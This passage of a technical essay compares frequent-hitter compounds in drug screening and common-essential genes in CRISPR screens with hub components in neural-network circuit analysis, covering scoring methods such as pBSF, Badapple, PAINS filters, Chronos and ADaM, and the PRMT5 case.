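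### Judging a compound by its history

Counter-screens cost money, and a laboratory that has run hundreds of screens already has a record of how often each compound hits. Nissink and Blackburn (2014), in *Quantification of frequent-hitter behavior based on historical high-throughput screening data*, turned such records into a score. Their method, the binomial survivor function, treats each assay as the toss of a heavily weighted coin. If a compound has been through $n$ assays, and a typical compound hits with probability $p$, the chance of at least $k$ hits is

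$$\mathrm{BSF}(k, n, p) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}, \qquad \mathrm{pBSF} = -\log_{10} \mathrm{BSF}$$

The usual cutoff is a pBSF of 2, meaning a typical compound would hit as often as a flagged one less than 1% of the time. The average hit probability in a large set of public screens is 0.0078, so a typical compound would be expected to get 0.78 hits in 100 assays.

| Hits | Assays | Chance of at least this many | pBSF | Flagged? |
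|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.044 | 1.4 | No |
| 4 | 100 | 0.0080 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 0.075 | 1.1 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0026 | 2.6 | Yes |

The last row shows that two hits in ten assays can be enough for a flag. That many hits is surprising for a typical compound, but both might come from assays of closely related proteins. Nissink and Blackburn allowed for compounds with few results, extended the method to particular classes of target and technology, and gave examples of wrong labels caused by bias in the historical data.

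The average of 0.0078 comes from Goodwin, Shahtahmassebi and Hanley (2020), in *Statistical models for identifying frequent hitters in high throughput screening*, who tried the method on 872 public screens covering almost 1.76 million compounds. About 420,000 of the compounds had results from 50 or more tests. If every compound were typical, the cutoff would flag at most 1% of these, or some 4,200. It flagged 42,264. (The formula that the paper prints is only the first term of the sum above, which would also give high scores to compounds that hit much less often than expected. If the calculation used that formula, some of the 42,264 are not frequent hitters at all.)

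Goodwin and colleagues took the tenfold excess of flagged compounds as a sign that the model was wrong, rather than that the library contained a great many bad compounds. The model also predicted far fewer compounds with unusually low numbers of hits than the data contained. Hit rates ranged from 0% to almost 70% across screens, but giving each screen its own probability hardly improved the fit. The model failed because it assumed that all compounds apart from a few offenders have the same chance of hitting. When the researchers replaced this assumption with a gamma distribution, in which the expected number of hits varies smoothly from compound to compound, the excess of frequent hitters shrank to about 1,000. The compounds' hit rates formed a continuum, with no clear boundary between normal compounds and frequent hitters.

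This is a reason to be cautious about defining hubs by a significance test. Such a test can easily show that some components appear in more circuits than they would if all components were equally likely to appear. But nobody expects them to be equally likely, so this result does little to identify which components deserve separate treatment. The number of "significant" hubs will depend largely on what the researcher counts as a normal component.

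Goodwin and colleagues also note that screening 100,000 compounds in one assay teaches us a lot about the assay and very little about each compound. Attribution on a single task has the same limitation, since it scores thousands of components once each. A compound's or component's record has to be fairly long to be useful. In AstraZeneca's data, the binomial method needed roughly 10 to 30 assays per compound, depending on the technology, before it identified interfering compounds better than a model trained on counter-screen results and chemical structure. Li and Subramani's panel had six tasks. A researcher may learn more about a suspected hub from one well-chosen control experiment than from several additional tasks.

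Badapple, a method developed at the University of New Mexico, handles sparse records by pooling them. It scores scaffolds, the core structures that families of compounds share, so that a compound with few results can inherit evidence from its relatives. Yang, Ursu and colleagues (2016), in *Badapple*, define the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_A}{s_T + \mathrm{med}(s_T)} \times \frac{a_A}{a_T + \mathrm{med}(a_T)} \times \frac{w_A}{w_T + \mathrm{med}(w_T)} \times 10^5$$

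$s$ counts the substances with the scaffold, $a$ the assays in which they appeared and $w$ the individual samples. The subscript $T$ means tested, $A$ means active, and med is the median over the whole dataset. Without the medians, each fraction would be a plain hit rate. Adding the median to the denominator lowers the fraction most when there is little evidence. Suppose the median number of assays were 100 and two scaffolds were each active in half their assays. A scaffold active in 5 of 10 would get an assay fraction of 5/110, or 0.05, while one active in 250 of 500 would get 250/600, or 0.42.

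Scores of 300 or more count as a strong indication of promiscuity, and 383 of 146,024 scaffolds scored that high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are arbitrary and chose them partly because chemists have time to examine only a limited number of warnings. Activity was nevertheless concentrated in a few scaffolds, with 1.4% accounting for half of all active samples. The University of New Mexico announced a complete rewrite on its *Badapple* page in May 2025, but the web application still uses the same formula.

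Neither Badapple nor the binomial method distinguishes artefacts from real activity on many targets. Yang and colleagues accept this because they consider a compound that hits everywhere generally undesirable, whatever the reason. That policy is sensible for choosing which compounds to develop, but it would be a poor one for explaining how a network works.

Duplicate assays also distort these scores, because several hits on the same target do not show that a compound is promiscuous. For a later generation of models that predict frequent hitters, Stork removed compounds that looked promiscuous only because they were active on structurally similar proteins. A panel of attribution tasks has the same problem if several of the tasks are multiple-choice, as in Li and Subramani's panel.

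### Structural alerts and their critics

A new compound has no assay history, but screeners can still check its structure. In *New substructure filters for removal of pan assay interference compounds (PAINS)* (2010), Baell and Holloway published 480 substructures that they associated with frequent hitting. The filters became popular with journals and laboratories because software can quickly check a library of any size against them.

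The evidence behind the filters for pan-assay interference compounds (PAINS) was narrower than the name "pan-assay" suggests. Baell and Holloway identified substructures shared by compounds in a screening library that were active in several of six assays. All six assays measured whether a compound keeps two proteins from binding, and all used a technology called AlphaScreen, which attaches the two proteins to different beads. When the proteins bind and bring the beads together, light shone on one bead makes the other glow. A compound that separates the proteins dims the glow, but so does one that sticks to the beads or destroys the short-lived form of oxygen that passes between them. A compound can therefore hit in all six assays only because it interferes with AlphaScreen. Baell and Holloway disclosed that they had used a single detection technology, and added that other researchers had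 reported activity for such compounds in many different assays.

Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha (2017), in *Phantom PAINS*, tested the alerts on public data. Of the 480 alerts, 328 (68%) were based on four or fewer compounds. They found that 97% of the compounds with alerts were infrequent hitters, and that 87 approved drugs contained at least one alert. In the same year, *How frequently are pan-assay interference compounds active?* also reported a low overall hit frequency, across more than 23,000 extensively tested compounds.

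Hit counts cannot show why a compound hits. A later test on AstraZeneca's own data avoided this problem by using results from artefact assays, which contain every ingredient except the target protein, so anything active in them must be interfering with the technology. The alerts identified only 9% of the compounds that interfered with AlphaScreen, and only 1.5% for two other technologies, which measure energy passing between fluorescent dyes. These figures may somewhat understate the alerts' value, because the company might already have removed many compounds with alerts from its library, and Baell and Holloway's data came from tests at high concentrations.

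Baell and other defenders of the PAINS concept reply that people have misused it. In 2018, he and Nissink published a review of its uses and limitations, with a much shorter list of the 13 best-established substructures. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* checked a list of essential medicines and found PAINS substructures in 12 drugs, or 3%, and the shorter list also flags all 12. These drugs do not refute the warning, which concerns what one can conclude from a screening hit. Chemists have much stronger evidence than a single screen that these drugs work.

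The defenders can also point to the harm done by ignoring such warnings. According to *Biology must develop herd immunity against bad-actor molecules*, results obtained with these compounds can usually be reproduced, but the compounds are not selective in the way researchers believe. Suppliers then sell them as selective research tools, and later studies build on the mistake. A circuit made up mostly of general components could mislead people in the same way, since the task will fail for anyone who repeats the ablation.

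Some data support the alerts. Goodwin and colleagues found suspected PAINS substructures in 429 of the 1,000 most active compounds in the public screens. This is compatible with Capuzzi's finding that most compounds with alerts rarely hit. If 5,000 compounds in a library of 100,000 have an alert, and 97% of those are infrequent hitters, the other 150 are frequent hitters. If another 200 frequent hitters have no alert, then 43% of all frequent hitters have one, and a compound with an alert is about 14 times as likely to be a frequent hitter as a compound without. The alert is informative, but rejecting every compound that has one would discard 4,850 infrequent hitters to remove 150 frequent hitters, and would leave 200 frequent hitters in the library.

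The dispute over AlphaScreen suggests that researchers should check a list of hubs compiled with EAP-IG on relevance patching before using it to filter that method's results, and vice versa.

### What chemists do with a flag

Current advice is to treat a flag as a reason for further testing. *The Ecstasy and Agony of Assay Interference Compounds* warns that without suitable controls, 80% to 100% of the initial hits from a screen can be artefacts. In 2017, eight journals of the American Chemical Society adopted a joint policy that requires authors to check new active compounds for known undesirable structures and to confirm the activity of flagged compounds in at least two different assays. The policy does not forbid publishing flagged compounds. NERDD's *Documentation of Hit Dexter 2.0*, which accompanies one of Stork's prediction models, states that chemists should use the model's predictions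 to set priorities and not as "a hard filter for discarding compounds". *E-GuARD*, a more recent method for predicting interference, is also meant to help set priorities, because counter-screens are expensive and laboratories cannot run them on every compound.

In *Enhancing toxicological interpretation and reporting of in vitro high-throughput screening data*, toxicologists looked for chemicals that might interfere with assays by glowing or inhibiting luciferase. They used direct measurements of interference where these existed, and computer predictions only for the roughly 500 chemicals without any. If a chemical was active in an assay it might interfere with, they flagged that result. They kept the chemical in the dataset, along with its results from assays that use other signals.

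Many laboratories still reject compounds on structure alone. *High-Throughput Screening Identifies Small-Molecule Inhibitors of the Tau-LRP1 Interaction* describes a search for compounds that stop tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, from binding to a receptor on cells. The researchers first removed compounds with PAINS substructures, reactive groups or a record of promiscuity in fluorescence assays, then filtered out compounds that fluoresce, leaving 359 hits. They measured dose-response curves for 168 hits and bought 49 as fresh powder to avoid samples that had degraded in storage. They tested each powder in the original assay and in an artefact assay, in which both fluorescent dyes attach to a single protein unrelated to tau. A compound that dims the signal in the artefact assay must be affecting the dyes or the way they attach. A confirmed hit had to have an IC50 at least 1.5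 times higher in the artefact assay than in the original, meaning that it took more of the compound to produce the false signal than the true one.

The artefact assay tests for the suspected mechanism, whereas the structural filter only predicts it, so compounds the filter removes at the start are never tested for it. This may be reasonable when a library holds hundreds of thousands of alternatives and the aim is to find one good drug, but *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* cautions that a flag does not prove a compound inactive, toxic or unusable. Researchers explaining a network cannot choose a substitute for a flagged head in the same way. If the model uses that head to add two numbers, a correct explanation of how the model adds must include it. Researchers should therefore test a flagged head, for example by replacing its output with its average or by scoring it again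 with a different method, and leave it out of the explanation only if the results justify it.

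## How CRISPR screens separate genes every cell needs from selective ones

Many frequent hitters in drug screening are artefacts, but most genes that score high in every genetic screen do so because cells really need them. Cells cannot survive long without ribosomes, which build their proteins, so genes for ribosome parts look important in almost any kind of cell. Cancer researchers usually want a gene that some tumours need and healthy tissue can do without, because a drug against it might kill the tumour without harming the patient. So they must separate common-essential genes, which nearly all tested cell lines need to grow, from selective dependencies, which some cell lines need much more than others. (A cell line is a population of cells, usually from a tumour, that keeps growing in the laboratory.) Genes correspond to the components of a neural network, and cell lines to tasks.

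Much of the data comes from the Cancer Dependency Map (DepMap), a project of the Broad Institute in the United States and the Sanger Institute in Britain. Krill-Burger, Dempster and colleagues (2023) analysed 403 DepMap cell lines in *Partial gene suppression improves identification of cancer vulnerabilities*. On average, 63% of the genes a cell line depended on were also needed by nearly all the other lines. Most hits from one screen are therefore genes that cells need in general, much as most of the heads and MLP blocks in the circuits Li and Subramani found were general components.

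### From guide counts to gene effects

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing system in which a protein, Cas9, cuts DNA wherever it matches a short piece of RNA called a guide. The cell repairs the cut, often badly enough to disable the gene. In a pooled knockout screen, experimenters disable thousands of genes in one flask, each in a different small group of cells, and find out which groups shrink. Cancer Dependency Map at Sanger's *CRISPR*, a page documenting the institute's data, gives the numbers for a typical screen:

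1. Build a library of guides. Sanger's has 90,709 guides for 18,009 genes, or about five per gene.
2. Use a virus to deliver the library to cells that already make Cas9, so that each guide enters about 100 cells.
3. Let the cells grow, in this case for 14 days.
4. Sequence the guides in the surviving population and count them. If a guide has become rarer, the cells carrying it have died or divided more slowly.

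Turning the counts into a score for each gene takes some care, because a guide doesn't disable its target in every cell. About 20% of the small insertions and deletions that follow a cut keep the gene's reading frame intact, and the protein may still work. Dempster, Boyle and colleagues (2021), in *Chronos*, model the number of cells carrying a guide as a mixture of two groups:

$$N(t) = N(0)\left(p\,e^{R^{*}t} + (1-p)\,e^{Rt}\right)$$

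Here $p$ is the probability that the guide disables the gene, $R$ is the normal growth rate, and $R^{*}$ is the growth rate without the gene. The gene's effect is the fractional change in growth rate, $R^{*}/R - 1$.

Suppose guide A disables an essential gene in 80% of cells, which then stop dividing. Guide B disables a less important gene in every cell and slows growth by 23%. The table gives each guide's abundance as a share of what it would be if the guide were harmless.

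| Doublings of unaffected cells | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 4% |

After ten doublings, the two genes look equally important. After twenty, guide B has almost disappeared, but guide A persists in the 20% of cells that escaped. Measuring at several times can therefore distinguish a strong effect with a poor guide from a weaker effect with a good one.

Screens also differ in quality, so analysts rescale the scores of each cell line against genes whose importance they already know. If $x_g$ is a gene's raw score, $m_0$ the median for known non-essential genes and $m_1$ the median for common-essential genes, then

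$$\text{gene effect} = \frac{x_g - m_0}{m_0 - m_1}$$

A gene effect of 0 means that losing the gene does not affect growth, and −1 is the median effect of losing a common-essential gene. If $m_0$ is 0 and $m_1$ is −2, a raw score of −1.2 becomes −0.6. In poor screens, the rescaling amplifies noise. If the common-essential genes in one cell line have a median raw score of only −0.5, every score in that line doubles.

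### Rules for common-essential genes

DepMap's researchers define common-essential genes by rank. Within each cell line, they rank all genes from most to least needed and divide each rank by the number of genes, so that 0 is the most essential and 1 the least. They then take the 90th percentile of each gene's ranks across cell lines, which gives its rank in a line that needs it less than about 90% of the others do. If the gene is still among the most needed in that line, it is common-essential. *Agreement between two large pan-cancer CRISPR-Cas9 gene dependency data sets* (Dempster, Pacini and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the rule with the ribosomal gene RPS8, which is among the strongest dependencies even of the cell lines that need it least.

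The table applies the rule to five invented genes in eleven cell lines, with an assumed cutoff of 15%. Each gene's ranks are percentages, sorted from the line that needs the gene most to the line that needs it least. With eleven lines, the 90th percentile is the second-highest value.

| Gene | Rank in each cell line (%) | 90th percentile | Common-essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | Yes |
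| B | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 62 | 11 | Yes |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 38, 55 | 38 | No |
| D | 1, 1, 41, 55, 60, 68, 74, 80, 88, 93, 97 | 93 | No |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 | 12 | Yes |

Gene B passes even though one line barely needs it, which is useful if that line's screen went wrong. Gene C fails because two lines can survive without it, although most lines need it more than they need gene E. Gene E passes because it ranks fairly high in every line. The rule doesn't account for the three lines that need gene E far more than the rest.

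Researchers set the cutoff by plotting the 90th-percentile ranks of all genes. The ranks form two humps, one of widely needed genes and a much larger one of other genes, and the cutoff is the lowest point between them. Krill-Burger and colleagues obtained 1,867 common-essential genes this way, and using the 80th or 95th percentile gives a fairly similar list. The hit rates of drug-like compounds, however, formed a continuum with no natural place to cut. A researcher who wants to list hubs in a network should first plot the components' scores to see whether they form two groups or a continuum.

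Even with a natural cutoff, the list of common dependencies varies with the experiment. Dempster and Pacini's team compared 147 cell lines that the Broad and Sanger institutes had screened independently. They found 1,031 common dependencies in both datasets, another 397 only in the Broad data, and 260 only in the Sanger data. The results differed mainly because the institutes used different guides and ran their experiments for different lengths of time.

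The Sanger Institute uses the adaptive daisy model (ADaM). In the picture behind the name, each cell line's essential genes form a petal, and the genes that most petals share form the centre of the daisy. The original daisy model required a gene to be essential in at least three of five cell lines, an arbitrary number. Vinceti, Karakoc and colleagues (2021), in *CoRe*, explain how ADaM derives the number from the data:

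1. Mark each gene as essential or not in each cell line.
2. For every possible number $n$, list the genes that are essential in at least $n$ lines.
3. Work out what share of a reference set of known essential genes is on the list. This share falls as $n$ rises.
4. Shuffle the table repeatedly to find how many genes would reach $n$ lines by chance, and compare this with the real number. The excess over chance grows as $n$ rises.
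5. Choose the largest $n$ that gives a good balance between the two.

For a large collection, the analyst does this separately for each type of cancer, then uses the same procedure to decide in how many types a gene must be essential to count as one every cell needs. Each cancer type counts once in the second round, so a type with many cell lines cannot dominate the result. The same approach could keep three multiple-choice tests from dominating a panel of neural network tasks.

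Vinceti and colleagues provide a strict method, ADaM, and a looser one, a version of the rank rule. They recommend the strict method for compiling a reliable list of essential genes, because false entries do the most harm there. They recommend the looser one for removing potentially toxic drug targets, because missing a dangerous gene is worse than losing a safe one. For a researcher explaining a network, wrongly discarding part of the mechanism is usually a worse mistake than keeping a hub, which favours a strict definition of hubs.

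ADaM needs a reference set of genes already known to be essential, and network researchers have no established equivalent. ADaM also cannot compensate for a narrow panel. Sanger has begun to screen organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that resemble tissue, but had enough samples to analyse only three cancer types. Sanger warns in its documentation that the resulting list does not fully represent cancers in general.

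### Statistics for selective dependencies

A gene that fails the test for common essentiality is not necessarily selective, since most such genes matter to no cell line at all. Researchers therefore test for selectivity separately. The commonest statistic compares two descriptions of a gene's effects across cell lines, a normal distribution and a skewed distribution with heavier tails:

$$\mathrm{LRT} = 2\left[\ln(\text{likelihood, skewed}) - \ln(\text{likelihood, normal})\right]$$

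If most cell lines score near 0 and a handful score far below, the normal distribution fits badly and the statistic is large. Krill-Burger and colleagues call a gene strongly selective, as with the cancer gene BRAF, if the statistic is at least 100 and the outlying lines need the gene more than the others do. The statistic tends to grow with the number of cell lines, so a threshold suited to hundreds of lines would not work for a panel of six tasks.

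This test can miss a gene that half the cell lines need, because the effects of losing it may not be skewed across lines. For such genes, Krill-Burger and colleagues estimate the probability that each line depends on the gene and calculate how much this probability varies between lines. They set the threshold for this variation using 643 genes that are switched off in all 403 lines. Losing an inactive gene should make no difference, so any variation in its scores is noise. A gene counts as a high-variance dependency if it varies more than 99% of these inactive genes do.

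Scores for strongly selective genes agree reasonably well between studies. In the comparison between the Broad and Sanger institutes, 49 genes were strongly selective in at least one dataset, and the median correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.63. Across all genes it was 0.19, as expected when most genes hardly vary. One of the 49, HSPA5, was selective in the Sanger data but a common dependency in the Broad data. It accounted for about half of the cases in which only the Broad data classified a cell line as dependent on one of the 49 genes. A few genes near the boundary between selective and common can therefore produce much of the apparent disagreement between two studies.

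### Damage from cutting amplified DNA

A CRISPR screen can also make a gene look important when the cell doesn't need it. Tumour cells often carry many extra copies of a stretch of DNA. A guide for any gene in that stretch makes Cas9 cut every copy, and many cuts at once harm a cell whatever the gene does. Rosenbluh, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Complementary information derived from CRISPR Cas9 mediated gene deletion and suppression*, describe this as a gene-independent response that grows with the number of target sites. It can be mistaken for selectivity because the gene appears to matter only in the cell lines that have extra copies of it.

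DepMap's researchers have corrected for the damage in two main ways. CERES uses the measured number of copies in each cell line to estimate the harm caused by cutting and separate it from the effect of losing the gene. CRISPRcleanR, which the Sanger Institute uses, works without copy-number measurements. It arranges the guides by their position on the genome and finds stretches where neighbouring guides all became rarer. Neighbouring genes usually have unrelated functions, so a shared effect suggests an artefact, and the program shifts the whole stretch back to the average for the genome.

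For example, nine of ten neighbouring genes might score −0.5 and the tenth −1.5, in a cell line whose overall average is 0. The average for the stretch is −0.6, so the correction adds 0.6 to every score. The nine genes end up at 0.1 and the tenth at −0.9, which suggests that the cells do need the tenth gene. This matters for cancer genes such as ERBB2, because cell lines with extra copies of ERBB2 do depend on it more. Discarding every gene in an amplified region would remove these real effects along with the false ones caused by cutting. The correction could still go wrong if several important genes were neighbours, because their real effects would look like damage from cutting.

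Another check is to silence genes without cutting them. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a disabled form of Cas9 that binds to the DNA and blocks the cell from reading the gene. Rosenbluh and colleagues found that CRISPRi had no bias towards regions with altered copy number and still identified 92% of core essential genes, against 98% for cutting. But it produced false positives among pairs of genes that share one control region and face in opposite directions, presumably because blocking one gene also blocks its neighbour. The two methods are most convincing where their results agree, because their known artefacts have different causes.

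### Removing a signal that many genes share

DepMap's scores form a table with a row for each gene and a column for each cell line. Genes that work together tend to matter in the same cell lines, so their rows correlate, and biologists use these correlations to guess what unfamiliar genes do. In *A method for benchmarking genetic screens reveals a predominant mitochondrial bias*, Rahman, Billmann and colleagues (2021) checked the strongest correlations against a catalogue of 1,697 protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that act as a unit. At the threshold where half of the predicted pairs were correct, they found 3,348 correct pairs. About 76% came from two complexes, both in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

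Size is part of the reason, because a complex of 80 genes contains 3,160 pairs and a complex of five contains ten. The mitochondrial genes also vary together unusually strongly. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this may have less to do with which cells need the genes than with the timing of the screen and the stability of the proteins. Stable proteins remain in a cell after it loses the gene, so the harm could appear sooner in some cell lines than in others. Unlike common-essential genes, which have high scores in every column, the mitochondrial genes have scores that differ between columns, and the same pattern of differences recurs in hundreds of rows and hides weaker patterns.

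Hassan, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality reduction methods for extracting functional networks from large‐scale CRISPR screens*, tried to subtract the pattern. Their simplest method is principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across cell lines that account for most of the variation. If $M$ is the table and the columns of $L_n$ are its $n$ strongest patterns, then

$$M_{\text{cleaned}} = M - M L_n L_n^{\top}$$

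The second term is the part of each gene's row that those patterns can reproduce. Subtracting it leaves what is specific to that gene. They also used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row to very few numbers and reconstructs the row from them, and subtracted the reconstruction. Their third method, robust principal component analysis, splits the table into a part built from a few broad patterns and a part with few large entries, and keeps the second part.

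Choosing how much to subtract was difficult because different complexes became clearest at different settings. Hassan and colleagues therefore cleaned the table at several settings, built a network of similar genes from each version and merged the networks. This method, which they call onion normalisation, worked best with robust principal component analysis. Before cleaning, the 15,000 strongest links connected 1,524 genes in 290 clusters, and most of the links were in one large mass containing many mitochondrial genes. After cleaning, the strongest 15,000 connected 12,017 genes in 2,073 clusters.

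Those totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because 15,000 links drawn at random among the table's 18,119 genes would connect about 14,700 of them. Comparisons with known biology are better evidence. After cleaning, the correlations recovered more of the known complexes outside the mitochondria. Cleaning the similarities between cell lines in the same way also made it much easier to predict which tissue a line came from, raising the median F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.2 to 0.4. One newly visible cluster had thirteen genes, twelve of which help regulate metals in the cell. Its score for internal similarity rose from 1.9 to 43.8 after cleaning. The thirteenth gene, KPRP, is largely unstudied, and Hassan and colleagues propose that it also helps regulate metals.

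Subtracting a dominant signal can also destroy information. The autoencoder removed the mitochondrial signal most efficiently, but it also weakened the signal from many other complexes. Hassan and colleagues stress that the mitochondrial signal is biologically relevant, and that their method is for mapping relationships between genes, not for analysing individual dependencies. Similarly, removing the shared pattern from a table of attribution scores by component and task might show which components work together, but the remaining scores would no longer measure how much a task depends on a component.

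### PRMT5, a common-essential gene worth keeping

A researcher interested only in selective dependencies might start by deleting every common-essential gene. A drawback is that this filter would remove PRMT5, which is common-essential in the CRISPR data of Krill-Burger and colleagues. PRMT5 encodes an enzyme that helps regulate gene activity and RNA processing, and most cells need it.

Some cells need the PRMT5 enzyme more than others. According to *The Discovery of TNG456*, about 10–15% of human cancers have lost the MTAP gene, because it lies next to a tumour-suppressor gene that cancers often lose. Without MTAP, a small molecule called MTA builds up in the cell and partly blocks PRMT5. This leaves the cell with little more PRMT5 activity than it needs to survive, so it is unusually sensitive to any further loss.

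The CRISPR data already showed that cell lines without MTAP depended on PRMT5 more than the others did ($p = 4.6 \times 10^{-8}$). A researcher who compared the two groups would have found this difference, unless they had first discarded the common-essential genes, which include PRMT5.

The common-essential label was still a correct warning of toxicity. Open Targets' *Core Gene Essentiality*, the documentation for a database of drug targets, treats the label as a safety flag because patients are unlikely to tolerate a drug that blocks such a gene. The first PRMT5 inhibitors blocked the enzyme in all cells, and *MTAP Loss and Pleural Mesothelioma (PM)* reports that harm to the blood and liver limited their doses. These drugs also did little for patients without the MTAP deletion. *MTAP Deletion as a Therapeutic Vulnerability in Cancer* cites response rates of 4 in 54 for one and 5 in 90 for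 another.

Newer inhibitors bind to PRMT5 only together with MTA, so they act mainly in cells where MTA has built up. *Methionine restriction in cancer* reports that 21.4% of 42 patients responded in an early trial of one of them, AMG 193, with no clinically significant bone marrow suppression. In October 2026, pharmaphorum's *ESMO26* (2026) reported that 82% of 22 patients with MTAP-deleted pancreatic cancer had responded to another, vopimetostat, combined with daraxonrasib. Daraxonrasib had already shown striking results by itself, so it is unclear how much vopimetostat added. Patients also tolerated the higher of the two tested doses poorly. The manufacturer hopes to begin a phase 3 trial in the first half of 2027. A third inhibitor, navlimetostat, is the furthest along in clinical development, and OncLive's *ESMO 2026* (2026) previewed trial data on its use with chemotherapy. PRMT5 is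 thus both a gene that nearly every cell needs and a promising target in particular cancers, so classifying it as only essential or only selective would be incomplete.

In a more casual analysis, *Cancer-Selective, Pan-Essential Targets from DepMap*, Constantin looked for genes that at least half of cancer lines need but normal cell lines need much less. An AI coding agent wrote the analysis and included a step to exclude DepMap's common-essential genes, but the step had no effect. All 1,556 hits were on DepMap's list, so a working filter would have removed them all, including the targets of two long-established chemotherapy drugs, methotrexate and doxorubicin, which were in the top 50. A reader spotted the fault because the hits included RPS8, a gene the filter should certainly have removed. Anyone who filters a list can check for such an entry.

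### Partial knockdown

Complete knockout is a poor way to compare how much different cells need an essential gene, because all of them die. Reducing the gene's activity by a limited amount can reveal the difference. Suppose a cell dies when its PRMT5 activity falls below 20% of normal, and that the build-up of MTA has already reduced activity to 40% in cells without MTAP. (These numbers are invented.)

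| PRMT5 activity | Normal cell | Cell without MTAP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 100% | 40% |
| After removing 60% of it | 40%, survives | 16%, dies |
| After removing all of it | 0%, dies | 0%, dies |

RNA interference (RNAi) makes such an experiment possible. It usually destroys only some of the RNA copies that a cell makes of a gene, so the cell still makes the protein, but less of it. When Krill-Burger and colleagues compared RNAi with CRISPR in the same 403 lines, the link between MTAP loss and PRMT5 was far stronger under RNAi ($p = 2.5 \times 10^{-34}$), where PRMT5 was a selective dependency.

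CRISPR identified about three times as many common-essential genes as RNAi did. Of the 1,867 genes that were common-essential under CRISPR, about 30% were also common-essential under RNAi, but about half were selective under RNAi. In contrast, 99.6% of the genes that were common-essential under RNAi were also common-essential under CRISPR. Some genes had effects that varied widely across cell lines under RNAi but not under CRISPR. When RNAi indicated that a particular line needed one of these genes, CRISPR indicated the same 99.2% of the time, but it also indicated that most of the other lines needed the gene.

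The extra selectivity in RNAi screens does not appear to be just noise, although RNAi is known to hit unintended genes and may silence a gene more thoroughly in some cell lines than in others. Krill-Burger and colleagues used data already corrected for unintended targets. For genes that were common-essential under CRISPR, they found that RNAi scores were easier than CRISPR scores to predict from other measurements of the cells, such as gene activity and copy number. The RNAi scores also more closely matched the cells' sensitivity to drugs against the same genes. Noise would produce neither result. About 35% of the accurate predictions involved genes for which cell lines with fewer copies were more sensitive to partial loss of the gene's activity, as the threshold explanation implies.

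For most other genes, CRISPR was the better method. It found 1.88 times as many strongly selective genes as RNAi, including some whose partial loss had no visible effect. Averaged over genes, its scores were also easier to predict unless more than about 75% of cell lines depended on the gene. Complete removal therefore suits genes that most cells can do without, and partial removal those that nearly all cells need. For a hub in a neural network, the equivalent of partial removal is to scale down its output instead of replacing it.

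The right amount of suppression differs from gene to gene, and RNAi offers little control over it. Krill-Burger and colleagues suggest replacing RNAi with a modified form of CRISPRi, because a guide that matches its target perfectly affects growth about as much as a knockout does. Guides with a single mismatched letter bind less well, and a set of them can produce effects ranging from none to full. An experimenter could use such a set to lower a gene's activity in steps and record the level at which each cell line stops growing.

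## Choosing comparison tasks, inputs, controls and units

A researcher who studies a network has to invent the tasks, write the prompts and decide what counts as a component. Any of these choices can change whether a component looks like a hub or a specialist. It is best to settle them before computing any scores, because changing them later means scoring everything again, and it is then tempting to keep whichever version gave the neatest result.

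### Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored components both with and without a second prompt for comparison. For a component with a single activation, the two scores are

$$\text{paired} = \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,g \qquad\qquad \text{unpaired} = a(x)\,g$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation on the prompt under study, $a(x')$ is the activation on its partner, and $g$ estimates how strongly the output responds to the component. The table applies both formulas to "The keys on the cabinet" and its partner "The key on the cabinet", with invented numbers. The output is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.)

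| Component | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | $g$ | Unpaired score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early block that processes every token | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Attention sink | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Neuron for plural subjects | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Neuron for the word "cabinet" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the partner prompt, the neuron for plural subjects ranks third, behind two components that have no special connection with verbs. With the partner prompt, the attention sink and the "cabinet" neuron drop out because they behave alike in both runs. The early block only falls from first to second, because it responds to any change of word, including a changed digit in a sum. Pairing cancels only components that behave alike on both prompts, so a component that behaves alike on two tasks, such as the early block, can remain.

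The choice of output also cancels the effect of some components. If the output is the difference between "are" and "is", a component that detects that a verb comes next and raises both equally doesn't change the output, so its score is zero.

The choice of partner prompt determines which components cancel out. For example, the prompt about Mary and John ends "John handed the menu to". If Mary hands over the menu in the partner prompt, both prompts require the model to find the repeated name and pick the other one. Components that recognise this kind of sentence cancel out, leaving mostly those that carry the identity of the repeated name. If Charlie hands over the menu instead, no name is repeated, so the components that detect repetition also differ between the runs and receive attribution scores. Both are reasonable experiments, but a researcher who uses one kind of partner for one task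 and the other kind for the next may find two different circuits for that reason alone.

Swapping the names can also make general damage look like a task-specific effect. Suppose the logit difference between Mary and John is +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the swapped one. A patch that only breaks the model will make the two names equally likely, for a difference of 0, which counts as half of the full effect. Hubs are the components that break a model when altered, so an effect of up to half the range could be general damage. A larger effect suggests that the patch carried over the other name.

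Arora and colleagues also withheld the partner sentences, measured each activation from zero, and still found small circuits for verb agreement. They then traced circuits for 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" without partners, and excluded 12 neurons from those circuits by hand. Without a partner to cancel the components that are active on every prompt, separating them from task-specific components depends more on the comparison tasks.

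### What each kind of comparison task rules out

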